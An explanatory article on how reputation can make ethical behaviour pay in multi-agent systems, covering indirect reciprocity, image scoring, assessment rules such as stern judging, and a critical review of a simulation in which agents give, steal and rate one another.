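# Reputation as an incentive for ethical behaviour in multi-agent systems, and what happens when bad acts cost no reputation

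## What reputation, ethical conduct and reputational cost mean

Reputation is what the members of a group think of one another's conduct, whether or not they have dealt with one another before. It can act as an incentive because people, firms and computer programs choose whom to deal with partly by what they have heard. Buyers return to a seller known for honest descriptions and avoid one known for fraud, so honesty can earn a seller more than fraud would. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) traces the problem of finding honest partners from the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean to online auctions, where buyers still learn the quality of the goods only after paying. Online markets now build in the incentive by letting the parties to a deal rate each other, a practice that Jøsang (2007) surveys in *Trust and Reputation Systems*.

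Reputation gives agents an incentive to behave ethically only if bad conduct damages it. In *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020) simulated a society of agents that give to and steal from one another. They inferred that in some societies, well-regarded agents might become less ethical as long as the change did not harm their reputation. "Ethical" and "reputation" have narrower meanings in that claim than in ordinary speech, and specialists do not all use the words in the same way.

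### Agents and their conflicts of interest

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, such as a worm, a thermostat, a company or a country. A multi-agent system is a collection of agents. Shoham and Leyton-Brown write in the textbook *Multiagent Systems* that earlier definitions of the term contradict one another, so they define it loosely as several autonomous entities whose information or interests diverge. Both kinds of divergence are relevant to reputation, because an agent whose interests differ from its partner's may gain by cheating, and its next partner may not know that it cheated. In the usual formal treatment, described in the multi-agent chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, each agent has its own utility, a number for how good an outcome is from that agent's point of view. Each agent tries to maximize its utility, but the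 outcome depends on what all the agents do.

Such agents can hurt each other even when both would gain by helping. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the story that later gave the game its name. A prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep silent.

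The donation game is a version without the prison, in which the cost of helping is explicit. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, treat it as a special case of the dilemma: each player may pay a cost *c* so that the other gains a larger benefit *b*. Hegde and colleagues set *b* at 5 and *c* at 2. An agent's payoff in one round is then:

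| | The other agent gives | The other agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives** | 3 | −2 |
| **The agent withholds** | 5 | 0 |

Withholding leaves an agent exactly 2 better off in either column, because giving takes 2 from the agent and doesn't change what it receives in that round. Two agents who reason this way end with 0 each. If both had given, each would have received 5 and given up 2, ending with 3. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than both giving, because an agent that gets 5 in one round and loses 2 in the next averages 1.5.

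Ordinary trade has the same structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two people each own a cap and prefer the other's, but each would most like to have both. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, but both do better if they swap than if they both keep their caps. Any market therefore needs a way around the dilemma. Reputation is one, because it can make what an agent receives later depend on what it gives now.

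### Opinion, reputation and reputational cost

To study that dependence, Hegde and colleagues give every agent an opinion of every other, a number from 0 to 1 that records how ethical it takes the other to be. All opinions start at 0.5. An agent's reputation is the average of the opinions that all the other agents hold of it. If $\Psi_x(A)$ stands for agent *x*'s opinion of agent *A*, and the society has *N* agents, then

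$$\text{reputation of } A = \frac{\sum_{x \neq A} \Psi_x(A)}{N-1}$$

Suppose four members of a five-member society rate the fifth at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The fifth member's reputation is the average of these ratings, 0.6, and it would be the same if all four had rated it 0.6. But an agent deals with members individually, so when their ratings differ this much, how well it does depends on whom it meets.

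Agents change their opinions of each other when they learn of each other's acts. The donation weight is how much one donation raises an observer's opinion of the donor, and the theft weight is how much one theft lowers an observer's opinion of the thief. A society has a positivity bias if the donation weight is larger, so that it rewards good acts more than it penalises bad ones. It has a negativity bias if the theft weight is larger. For example, if the donation weight is 0.01 and the theft weight is 0.03, one theft cancels three donations. A society is bias-free if the two weights are equal. "Bias" here means a difference between the weights, not prejudice against particular groups.

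A fall in reputation harms an agent only when others act on their lower opinion of it, for instance by withholding from it in the donation game or by taking their business elsewhere. The reputational cost of an act is the future benefit that the agent loses as a result. An agent that withholds in the donation game saves 2. If a later partner hears about it and refuses a gift it would otherwise have made, the agent loses 5 and is 3 worse off overall. If no later partner hears about it, or none of them cares, the reputational cost is zero and the agent keeps its 2.

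Some researchers define reputation as more than an average of opinions. Giardini and colleagues use "image" for an evaluator's own belief about someone and "reputation" for an evaluation that circulates, so a patient can know that John has a reputation as a good dentist without agreeing. Jøsang (2009), in lecture slides that do define reputation as an average of other people's trust, also allows that people can pass on a reputation without accepting it. The distinction matters in practice, because in one simulation that Giardini and colleagues cite, social knowledge soon stopped circulating when agents passed on only their own evaluations of one another. An average of opinions captures what agents believe at a given moment but leaves out talk that people repeat without believing, which may be a good part of how gossip makes or ruins a reputation.

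### Trust, first-hand experience and punishment

One party trusts another for a particular purpose. A parent may trust a neighbour to mind a child but not to mend a car. Jøsang adopts Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as one party's estimate of the probability that another will do something on which the first party's welfare depends. Reputation is only one input to that estimate, so a person can sensibly trust somebody with a bad reputation if they have private knowledge that outweighs the public view.

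The decision to rely on someone also depends on the alternatives. Jøsang gives the example of an old, worn rope that a person would refuse to climb down in a fire drill but would use in a real fire, without trusting it any more than before. Similarly, an agent with a poor reputation may still find partners who have nobody else to turn to, and it then loses little by behaving badly, even if everyone knows about it.

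First-hand experience usually carries more weight than hearsay, but an agent may have to be cheated to learn that a partner cheats. As Giardini and colleagues point out, reputation provides most of the benefit of evaluating a partner without having to deal with it directly. Reputation also increases what a cheat stands to lose. A cheat known only to its victims can keep finding new ones, but once victims talk, a single act of cheating can spoil its dealings with agents it has never met.

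Reputational cost also differs from formal punishment. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, separate institutional control, in which a central authority watches agents and may punish them, from social control, in which the agents themselves avoid partners who behave badly. An authority can check whether an agent broke the rules. It is much less able to judge whether the agent served its partner well, because that depends on what the partner wanted. Jøsang mentions online sellers who misrepresent a service in a jurisdiction where doing so may not be illegal. Customers can still warn each other there, although no court will act.

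Punishing also tends to lower the punisher's own payoff. Giardini and colleagues report from earlier research that costly punishment raises cooperation in a group but not its average payoff, and that in repeated games, cooperators who don't use costly punishment do better than those who do. In the donation game, by contrast, an agent that refuses to give to a known cheat keeps the 2 it would have given up.

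### What counts as ethical

In this literature, an agent is ethical if it helps others at some cost to itself, leaves their property alone, and keeps to agreements and shared rules. Hegde and colleagues study whether agents give or steal, and how far they cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that allows degrees of cooperation. Other simulations test whether agents obey a norm. In one that Giardini and colleagues describe, agents search a grid for scattered food, and the norm-abiding ones never attack an agent that is eating its own food. Their rivals attack whenever the eater is weaker. In mixed populations, the norm-abiding agents did worse than these rivals until they began telling each other who the cheaters were.

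This definition leaves out much of what people mean by ethics. The two robbers who keep silent "cooperate" in the technical sense, though their silence does not help the bank they robbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that benefiting oneself is not always wrong and that morality does not always require sacrifice. The definition also leaves out motive and whether a group's rules are good. According to Jøsang, the ethical norms of an online community generally have no precise definition, and certain key players shape them together with the average user. An agent could therefore lose standing for breaking an unjust rule, or gain it for enforcing one.

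These judgements also need not match an act's effect on the society's total welfare. In the simulation by Hegde and colleagues, a donation moves 20 units of wealth from the giver to a neighbour, and a theft moves 20 units from a neighbour to the thief. Neither changes the society's total wealth, but observers judge each act by whether it is a donation or a theft. In the donation game, by contrast, each gift creates a surplus of 3.

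### Acts, dispositions and standing

An ethical act is a single event, such as one donation. A disposition to act ethically is a tendency that shows over many occasions. Hegde and colleagues measure it by the level of ethics, written ε (epsilon), which is the probability that an agent donates rather than steals when it could do either. Whether an agent is thought ethical depends on what other agents believe, and they can believe it of an agent with any level of ethics.

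An agent's acts are imperfect evidence of its disposition. An agent with a level of 0.9 still steals at one opportunity in ten. Suppose half the agents in a society have a level of 0.9 and the other half have a level of 0.1. An observer who sees a stranger steal once should put the chance that the stranger belongs to the more ethical half at 10 per cent. Judging an agent by a single theft is more misleading over a longer period. Given twenty opportunities each, nearly nine in ten of the more ethical agents would steal at least once, so a society that shunned everyone after one theft would shun most of its more ethical members.

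When a rival slanders an honest agent, the agent's reputation can fall without any change in its disposition. The agent has always given and would give again, so its level of ethics is the same and it has committed no bad act, but others come to believe the story. The story can spread even through agents who do not believe it. Giardini and colleagues observe that some pass on evaluations they hold to be false, because sharing gossip marks them as members of the group. The target may never learn what others are saying, and so cannot answer it. It loses future benefits, but this is not a reputational cost in the sense above, because no act of its own caused the loss. The slander still weakens the incentive to behave ethically. If others will withhold from the agent whatever it does, it loses 2 with every gift and gets nothing back, and a theft can hardly make its position worse.

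An uncaught thief is in the opposite position. Its level of ethics is low, but its reputation may be excellent, particularly if it gives generously whenever others are watching. Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, is about such a case. The simulation by Hegde and colleagues cannot represent such a thief, because news of each theft reaches 80 per cent of the agents and the victim always knows who did it, whereas real victims often know only that something is missing.

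The uncaught thief also shows why it is difficult to assign an agent a single level of ethics. An agent that gives nine times in ten in public and once in ten in private has two levels, and observers can judge only the public one. Its reputation may match that of an agent that gives nine times in ten everywhere. When every act affects reputation, an agent that gives for the sake of future benefits behaves just like one that would give anyway, so observers cannot tell them apart. Their conduct differs only when a bad act has no reputational cost, and the question is therefore whether an agent stays ethical in that case.

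## How reputation can make ethical conduct pay

A selfish agent weighs what a bad act brings in now against what it will cost later. Refusing to give in the donation game saves the agent 2 at once. The later cost depends on how many others hear of the refusal, how much worse they then think of the agent, how far their opinion affects what they give it, and how often it will meet them. The agent has a selfish reason to refrain if

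$$q \times d \times v \times n > g$$

Here *g* is the immediate gain from the act, *q* is the share of agents who learn of it, *d* is the drop in their opinion of the agent, *v* is what one unit of opinion is worth to the agent in a later encounter, and *n* is the number of later encounters that count. The left-hand side is the agent's loss from a damaged reputation.

Suppose 80 per cent of agents hear of a refusal and each lowers its opinion of the refuser by 0.1. Suppose also that agents give with a probability equal to their opinion of the partner, and that an agent receives 5 each time a partner gives. If the refuser has ten encounters ahead of it, it can expect to lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 4 by refusing, twice the 2 it saved. With only four encounters ahead, it can expect to lose 1.6, so refusing leaves it better off.

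Because the four factors multiply, a large audience can make up for a small drop in opinion. But if any factor is zero, the reputational penalty is zero.

The share who learn of the act is zero if nobody sees it and the victim cannot tell who did it. It is effectively zero if the only agents who hear of it would never have met the offender again. This is the case when a restaurant overcharges tourists who were not coming back and its next customers have not heard about it.

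The drop in opinion is the gap between what observers think of an agent after a bad act and what they would have thought after a good one. With a donation weight of 0.01 and a theft weight of 0.03, observers' opinion of an agent that steals is 0.04 lower than if it had donated. The gap is zero if observers see nothing wrong in the act or think the victim deserved it.

A better reputation brings an agent no benefit if its partners treat everyone alike, whether they help everyone or no one. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, remarks that in such a society it would make little sense to strive for a good image.

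Later encounters give an agent a reason to protect its reputation only if it cares about them and they happen before others' opinion of it has recovered. An agent about to leave for good has no later encounters. The longer a bad reputation takes to mend, the more encounters it affects and the more a good reputation is worth.

The formula is an approximation, because the value of a unit of opinion can depend on the agent's current rating. For example, if partners help only agents they rate above 0.5, an agent that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 still gets their help, but one that falls from 0.55 to 0.45 gets none.

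### Indirect reciprocity and image scoring

Biologists and game theorists study this incentive as indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. The return for a good deed comes from a third party rather than the agent that was helped. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled it as a donation game in which pairs of players were repeatedly drawn at random and one player, the donor, could help the other. The donor's score rose by one if it helped and fell by one if it refused. Each player helped recipients whose score was at least its own threshold, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

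In one run with 100 players, each took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation on average, so the same two players rarely met again. After 166 generations, every player helped recipients with a score of zero or more and refused the rest. Helping did less well when a smaller share of players saw each act. When about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, strategies that helped newcomers made up 90 per cent of the total in populations of 20, but 47 per cent in populations of 50 and 18 per cent in populations of 100.

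Nowak and Sigmund also let players take their own score into account. When everyone knew every score, the most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while one's own score was below 1. These players stopped helping once their reputation was good enough, because most partners required a score of only 0. When only some players saw each act, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's own score reached 4. Players could not tell which of their helpful acts a future partner had seen, so they benefited from building up a margin. Both results support the suspicion that well-regarded agents behave less well when better conduct would gain them nothing.

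### How much partners need to know

Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model further to work out how well informed partners must be. In this version, a player has a good score if it helped on its last turn as donor and a bad score if it refused. Discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while defectors never help. A discriminator knows a recipient's score with probability *q*, and otherwise assumes it is good.

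Take a donor in a population of discriminators who all have good scores. If it refuses to help, it saves *c*, and its score is bad until its next turn as donor, when it can help and restore it. In each round it is as likely to be a recipient as a donor, so in a long game it will be a recipient once, on average, before that turn comes. On that occasion its partner knows the bad score with probability *q* and withholds *b*. The expected loss is *qb*, so helping pays if

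$$qb > c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

This is a special case of the four-factor condition. The score falls all the way from good to bad, so *d* is 1. A unit of opinion is worth *b*, and one later encounter counts. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, partners must know the score more than 40 per cent of the time. Nowak and Sigmund compare the result to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if their degree of relatedness exceeds *c/b*.

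A game that may end soon needs better-informed partners, because the donor may never have to face the consequences. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). For *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, this gives:

| Chance that a partner knows the score | Expected loss from refusing, in a long game | Average number of rounds needed for helping to pay |
|---|---|---|
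| 0.3 | 1.5 | helping never pays |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | more than 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | more than 3 |
| 1 | 5 | more than 2.3 |

Impatience has a similar effect. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that γ*q* must exceed *c/b* for agents that learn by trial and error and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. If *c/b* is 0.4, an agent with a γ of 0.8 needs partners to know its score more than 50 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent for an agent that values both payoffs equally.

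Not every model has this threshold. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where opinions and help vary by degrees, incomplete information mainly affects how quickly the society settles down, rather than whether cooperation is stable. Cooperation still needs a larger benefit relative to its cost if opinions respond weakly to conduct or help responds weakly to opinions, as the four-factor condition would suggest. The results for *q* may differ partly because the models make different assumptions about uninformed partners. Sigmund points out that in some models an uninformed partner gives a stranger the benefit of the doubt, while in others it has only missed the latest act and keeps its previous opinion. A persistent cheat can exploit the benefit of the doubt indefinitely, but partners that keep their previous opinions will eventually see it cheat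 and remember.

The *c/b* condition also assumes that partners discriminate. If only some do, the loss from refusing shrinks in proportion. With *b* = 5, *c* = 2, a long game and every score known, always helping beats never helping only if discriminators make up more than 40 per cent of the population. Unconditional helpers can therefore undermine the incentive. Once the defectors have died out, discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same, so their numbers drift at random. If the discriminators drift below the threshold, defectors can return. In Nowak and Sigmund's long runs, cooperation and defection alternated endlessly for this reason. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) reports a similar effect in a model of people living alongside artificial agents. Agents that always cooperated gave people a reason to defect,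 while those that discriminated promoted cooperation.

### The trouble with judging acts alone

Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a cheat gets the same bad score as a cheat that refuses to help an honest agent. With *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and partners who know the score half the time, the discriminator saves 2 by refusing but loses 2.5, so it would have done better to help the cheat. Because observers consider only what the donor did, any reason a donor has to help a good recipient is also a reason to help a bad one. If every agent acts on that reasoning, they all help everyone, a bad score has no consequences, and agents again gain by cheating.

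*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) states the problem in general form, assuming that all agents agree on who is good and who is bad. The reputational gain from helping is the difference helping makes to the donor's chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of a good reputation. This gain must exceed *c*, the payoff a donor gives up by helping, whenever donors are supposed to help, and be less than *c* whenever they are supposed to refuse. Under image scoring, the gain is the same whether the recipient is good or bad, so it cannot be above *c* in one case and below it in the other.

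Nowak and Sigmund still found discriminators stable because they tested them against defectors. In a population of discriminators who make no mistakes, nobody has a bad score, so nobody has to refuse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later studies, by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, in which cooperation was no longer stable once donors sometimes failed to give when they meant to. A donor that fails in this way gets a bad score. The next discriminator to meet it refuses to give and gets a bad score too, and other discriminators then refuse that one. The learning agents of Geng and colleagues avoid the dilemma only because the model has them refuse every bad recipient automatically.

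The flaw probably matters less in markets. As Sigmund notes, eBay's ratings also don't account for the other party's standing, yet its traders are remarkably honest. This is likely because buyers aren't rated when they avoid a bad seller, so they can shun cheats without hurting their own reputations.

### Taking the recipient's reputation into account

Where refusals do count, observers can distinguish justified ones from unjustified ones. Sigmund credits the idea to Sugden, who proposed in 1986 that an agent should lose its good standing only by refusing someone who is in good standing. This requires a different assessment rule, the rule by which observers decide whether an act makes the actor's reputation good or bad. A first-order rule depends only on the act. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule depends on the donor's previous reputation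 as well. Simple standing and stern judging are both second-order rules:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Both rules satisfy the condition of Glynatsi and colleagues. If donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, a good reputation under a second-order rule is worth exactly *b* in the long run, which is 5 in the running example. When the recipient is good, the donor earns a good reputation only by helping, so it gives up 2 to gain 5. When the recipient is bad, a donor under simple standing keeps a good reputation whether or not it helps, so it refuses rather than give up 2 for nothing. Under stern judging, a donor that helped a bad recipient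 would lose its good reputation as well as the 2.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 256 possible third-order rules, a set that includes the simpler ones. As Sigmund recounts, they found only eight that can sustain cooperation when a whole population adopts them. These rules, known as the leading eight, include simple standing and stern judging but no first-order rule. Under all eight, a donor that helps a good recipient earns a good reputation, even if its own was bad, and a donor that refuses to help one earns a bad reputation. A good donor that refuses to help a bad recipient keeps its good reputation. The rules differ in how observers judge a donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help one. In the simulations in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), learning agents also came to cooperate under simple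 standing and stern judging, but not under image scoring.

When agents agree on one another's reputations, the repair withstands a good deal of error. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that stern judging is stable if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)(1-\mu_e)(1-2\mu)}$$

where ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for a gift, μ<sub>e</sub> is the chance that a donor fails to give when it means to, and μ is the chance that observers assign the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, and no other errors, cooperation is stable as long as observers mistake fewer than 60 per cent of refusals for gifts. In other words, they must recognise more than 40 per cent of refusals, which is again *c/b*. If one intended gift in ten also fails and observers assign one reputation in ten the wrong way round, they can mistake at most about 44 per cent.

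A society is stable here if an agent gains nothing by departing from its rules of conduct while the others follow them. A society in which nobody helps is also stable, because a good reputation is worth nothing there and the first agent to help would only lose by helping. Stability also does not guarantee that an assessment rule would survive competition from other assessment rules. Sigmund reports that when some members of a population follow simple standing and the rest follow stern judging, neither group has an advantage.

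The repair also has a drawback. It lets agents refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation without damaging their own, whether or not the recipient deserves that reputation. Others can therefore refuse to help an honest agent who has been slandered, and under stern judging they would lose their own good reputations if they did help.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public reputations, meaning that all agents hold the same opinion of any given agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to having a central authority that observes everyone's conduct and assigns each agent a good or bad reputation. Without such an authority, reputations are private, meaning that each agent forms its own opinions from what it sees and hears. Opinions can then differ, and if the assessment rule depends on the recipient's reputation,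 one mistake can lead to many more.

Suppose Carl helps someone, but Ann mistakes this for a refusal and decides that he is bad. When she is next asked to help Carl, she refuses and believes she is justified. Ben saw Carl help and still thinks well of him, so he judges Ann's refusal unjustified and decides that she is bad. If Ben then refuses to help Ann, anyone who still thinks well of her will condemn him. The disagreement spreads even though everyone is following the same rule. Image scoring does not spread disagreement in this way, because observers who see the same act judge it alike, whatever they think of the recipient.

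Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested how well the leading eight withstand such disagreements in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their main simulations, each bystander had a 90 per cent chance of seeing a given act and a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. The benefit of help was five times its cost, twice the ratio in the running example. Players could follow one of the leading eight, always help or never help, and they tended to copy whoever was earning more. For four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, players followed the rule less than 1 per cent of the time and almost always ended up never helping. Consistent standing was the only rule that clearly prevailed, with players following it 89 per cent of the time. Even when everyone followed it and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once players misread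 more than 5 per cent of acts.

Those four rules failed partly because defectors could acquire good reputations from one another. Under each rule, a bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient becomes good. Two defectors with bad reputations can therefore gain good ones by refusing each other, although neither has helped anyone. When defectors made up a third of the population, followers of these rules considered between 31 and 50 per cent of the defectors good. Consistent standing prevents this because a bad donor that meets a bad recipient must help to regain a good reputation.

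Stern judging is also vulnerable to imperfect information. Sigmund describes simulations by Uchida in which even slight departures from perfect information eventually left every opinion in a population of stern judges equally likely to be good or bad, with no correlation between one agent's opinions and another's. When an agent helps someone, an observer is then as likely to consider the recipient bad, and so condemn the help, as to approve of it. The same odds apply when an agent refuses to help. On average, a bad act therefore harms an agent's reputation no more than a good one does, even though observers see and judge nearly every act. Opinions held up much better under simple standing. By Sigmund's rough calculation, about 82 per cent of them would still be good if one intended gift in twenty failed. But that figure is for a population without defectors, and simple standing fares badly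 when defectors are present.

Private opinions also create what Pires calls the punishment dilemma. An observer who sees a refusal often cannot tell whether the donor was exploiting a good agent or punishing a bad one. Agents that discriminate then end up with reputations not much better than those of defectors, so refusing to help agents with bad reputations no longer singles out the defectors. In Pires's model, artificial agents that discriminate can widen this reputation gap because they interact with more people than a person could, which gives observers more evidence of who defects.

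Hilbe and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is gossip. The players in their model never talk to each other, but in experiments gossip has aligned people's beliefs even when all of them had witnessed the same event. Gossip does not guarantee accuracy. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that participants in such experiments act on reports from third parties even when the reports are noisy. However, a mistake that everyone believes does less damage to cooperation than one that only some people believe. If Ben had also believed that Carl was bad, he would not have condemned Ann for refusing to help him. Carl would still have suffered unjustly, but the error would not have spread to Ann's reputation. The speakers must also mean the same thing by "good" and "bad". Among the language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), cooperation dropped sharply without a shared convention.

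Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that cooperation can be stable under imperfect information if agents keep numerical scores for one another instead of labelling each other good or bad. If an observer misreads one act by a long-standing helper, the helper's score drops only slightly, and the observer need not judge the helper bad. Tolerance can have a similar effect. Sigmund cites work by Berger in which agents sampled two of a partner's past acts, overlooked a single refusal, and sustained cooperation without considering the recipient's reputation. However, leniency also reduces the penalty for an occasional bad act. If observers overlook one refusal in two, an agent can refuse every other time and keep its good name.

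If neither talk nor better scoring makes opinions reliable, agents may stop relying on what they hear. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) mentions two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Players tended to ignore outside information as it became unreliable. A cheat then risks losing only the partners it has cheated.

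## A simulated society of more and less ethical agents

Researchers use evolutionary models of reputation to study whether helping survives when agents copy or inherit the strategies that earn the most. Hegde and colleagues instead gave agents different, fixed levels of ethics, let them trade, give and steal in one society for 1,500 rounds, and compared their wealth and reputations.

They argue that earlier simulations either gave agents ethical principles to act on or judged the agents' behaviour from outside. In their simulation, agents both act and judge one another. The judgements draw on virtue ethics, which considers the moral character of an act, and utilitarianism, which considers its effect on total welfare.

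### Everyday dealings

The agents live on a grid whose opposite edges join, so none is at a border. Each starts with 100 units of wealth and can interact only with agents in the eight surrounding cells. Every agent takes one turn per iteration, in an order that Hegde and colleagues reshuffle each time. An agent interacts with one neighbour on its own turn and, on average, one neighbour picks it, so it has about two interactions per iteration.

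Nineteen times out of twenty, the interaction is a continuous prisoner's dilemma, in which agents choose how far to cooperate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). With the donation-game payoffs of 5 and 2, an agent that cooperates at level $c_0$ with a partner that cooperates at level $c_1$ earns

$$5c_1 - 2c_0$$

If both agents cooperate at 0.5, each receives 1.5. If one raises its cooperation to 0.9, it loses 0.8 and its partner gains 2.

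An agent's level of ethics has no influence on how far it cooperates here. Before agent *A* deals with agent *B*, it asks its other neighbours what they think of *B*, and it cooperates at the average of their answers:

$$c_A = \frac{\sum_{x} w_A(x)\,\Psi_x(B)}{\sum_{x} w_A(x)}$$

The weight $w_A(x)$ is larger for neighbours that *A* considers more ethical. It follows half of a bell curve that peaks at an opinion of 1, so the differences are modest. A neighbour that *A* rates at 0 still counts about 61 per cent as much as one it rates at 1. Suppose *A* asks one neighbour of each kind about *B*, and the neighbour it rates at 1 answers 0.8 while the neighbour it rates at 0 answers 0.2. *A* then cooperates at 0.57, only a little above the plain average of 0.5.

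*A* decides how much to cooperate with *B* using only the neighbours' opinions of *B*, not its own. Even if *B* has just robbed *A*, *A* will still cooperate as far as those opinions warrant. *A*'s own opinion of *B* matters only when other agents ask for it.

After the exchange, each agent updates its opinion of the other in two parts. The virtue-ethics part adds 0.004 if the other agent cooperated at a level above 0.5, and subtracts 0.004 otherwise. The utilitarian part adds 0.002 if the exchange increased the society's total wealth, and subtracts 0.002 if it did not. Because the exchange creates $3(c_0 + c_1)$ units, total wealth increases whenever either agent cooperates at all. Almost every agent therefore receives the utilitarian bonus, including one that gave nothing to a generous partner. In practice, an opinion rises by 0.006 or falls by 0.002. The utilitarian part would have been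 a meaningful test if it had used a threshold of 3 units, the amount that two agents create when both cooperate at 0.5.

The virtue-ethics part has the same flaw as image scoring, because its updates reflect how well regarded an agent's neighbours are rather than how ethical the agent is. An agent that gives little to a disreputable partner goes down in that partner's opinion, even though it only did what its neighbours' opinions called for. An agent with well-regarded neighbours cooperates with them and goes up in their opinion, even if it steals whenever it can.

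### Giving and stealing

Each turn has a 0.05 probability of being a "moral interaction" instead, in which the agent either gives 20 units to a neighbour or takes 20 from one. This is four times the most an agent can gain from an everyday exchange. Hegde and colleagues made these interactions rare and large because they believe ethical choices make up a small share of real dealings but matter more than the rest. Their main experiments use what they call virtue agents, which give or steal according to their level of ethics.

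News of the act reaches 80 per cent of the society, and those who hear it adjust their opinions by the donation weight, normally 0.01, or the theft weight, normally 0.03. The theft weight is larger to reflect the thesis of psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues that bad events affect people more than good ones. Some of the simulation's experiments reverse or remove the difference between the weights. Opinions stay between 0 and 1.

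One theft can lower an agent's reputation by 0.024 because so many agents hear of it. In a society of 550, one everyday exchange can add at most about 0.00001, since only the partner's opinion changes. But everyday exchanges matter more than you would expect from these figures, because they happen far more often and change the opinions of neighbours, whom nearby agents are likely to consult.

To choose a target, a virtue agent calculates for each neighbour

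$$\frac{\text{its opinion of the neighbour} + 1}{\text{the neighbour's wealth} + 1}$$

An agent gives to the neighbour with the highest value and steals from the one with the lowest. It tends to give to poor neighbours it likes and steal from rich neighbours it dislikes. The rule draws on research showing that people like their gifts to make a tangible difference and that criminals prefer lucrative targets.

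Wealth counts for much more than opinion in this rule. The top of the fraction can only vary between 1 and 2, while wealth can grow from 100 to several thousand. A thief always chooses to rob a neighbour who is more than about twice as rich as any other, however good that neighbour's reputation.

### Thieves lead, then fall behind

To follow wealth over time, Hegde and colleagues simulated 250 virtue agents, 50 at each of five levels of ethics from 0.1 to 0.9. The less ethical agents were richer at first, but the more ethical ones overtook them. This happened sooner when gifts and thefts had a larger effect on opinions:

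| Donation weight | Theft weight | Iterations before the more ethical agents led | Average number of gifts and thefts per agent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.008 | 165 | about 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 88 | about 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 54 | about 3 |

The thieves' advantage lasted only a few thefts. Hegde and colleagues conclude that larger rewards for ethical acts greatly reduce the temporary advantage of unethical acts. Their figures don't establish this, because the theft weight rose with the donation weight in every step, so the larger penalties could have caused the reduction.

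Reputations stabilised after a few hundred iterations, but wealth kept growing, so the gap between rich and poor would probably have widened further if the simulation had run longer. In a larger society of 550 agents with eleven levels of ethics, from 0.01 to 0.99, agents' wealth and reputation after 1,500 iterations were steeply higher at higher levels of ethics. Hegde and colleagues conclude that unethical agents gain in the short term but are less prosperous in the long run.

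Most of the inequality came from the rare gifts and thefts. When agents made only everyday exchanges, the richest ended about 500 units ahead of the poorest. With gifts and thefts on one turn in twenty, the difference was about 4,000 units.

The transfers alone would have produced the opposite ranking. An agent gets about 75 chances to give or steal in 1,500 iterations. Over the run, an agent with a level of ethics of 0.1 takes 1,200 units more than it gives, while one at 0.9 gives 1,200 more than it takes. The more ethical agent can make up this 2,400-unit gap through everyday exchanges, because partners cooperate more with agents that others think well of. If its reputation is 0.17 higher throughout the run, the extra cooperation is worth about 2,400 units.

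Hegde and colleagues suggest another reason, that thieves are less likely to target agents with good reputations. This may be true early on, when everyone has similar wealth. Later, the more ethical agents are also richer, and the targeting rule directs thieves to rich neighbours and givers to poor ones. Both kinds of transfer then tend to reduce the ethical agents' lead, so the lead must come from everyday cooperation.

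### How long a theft takes to backfire

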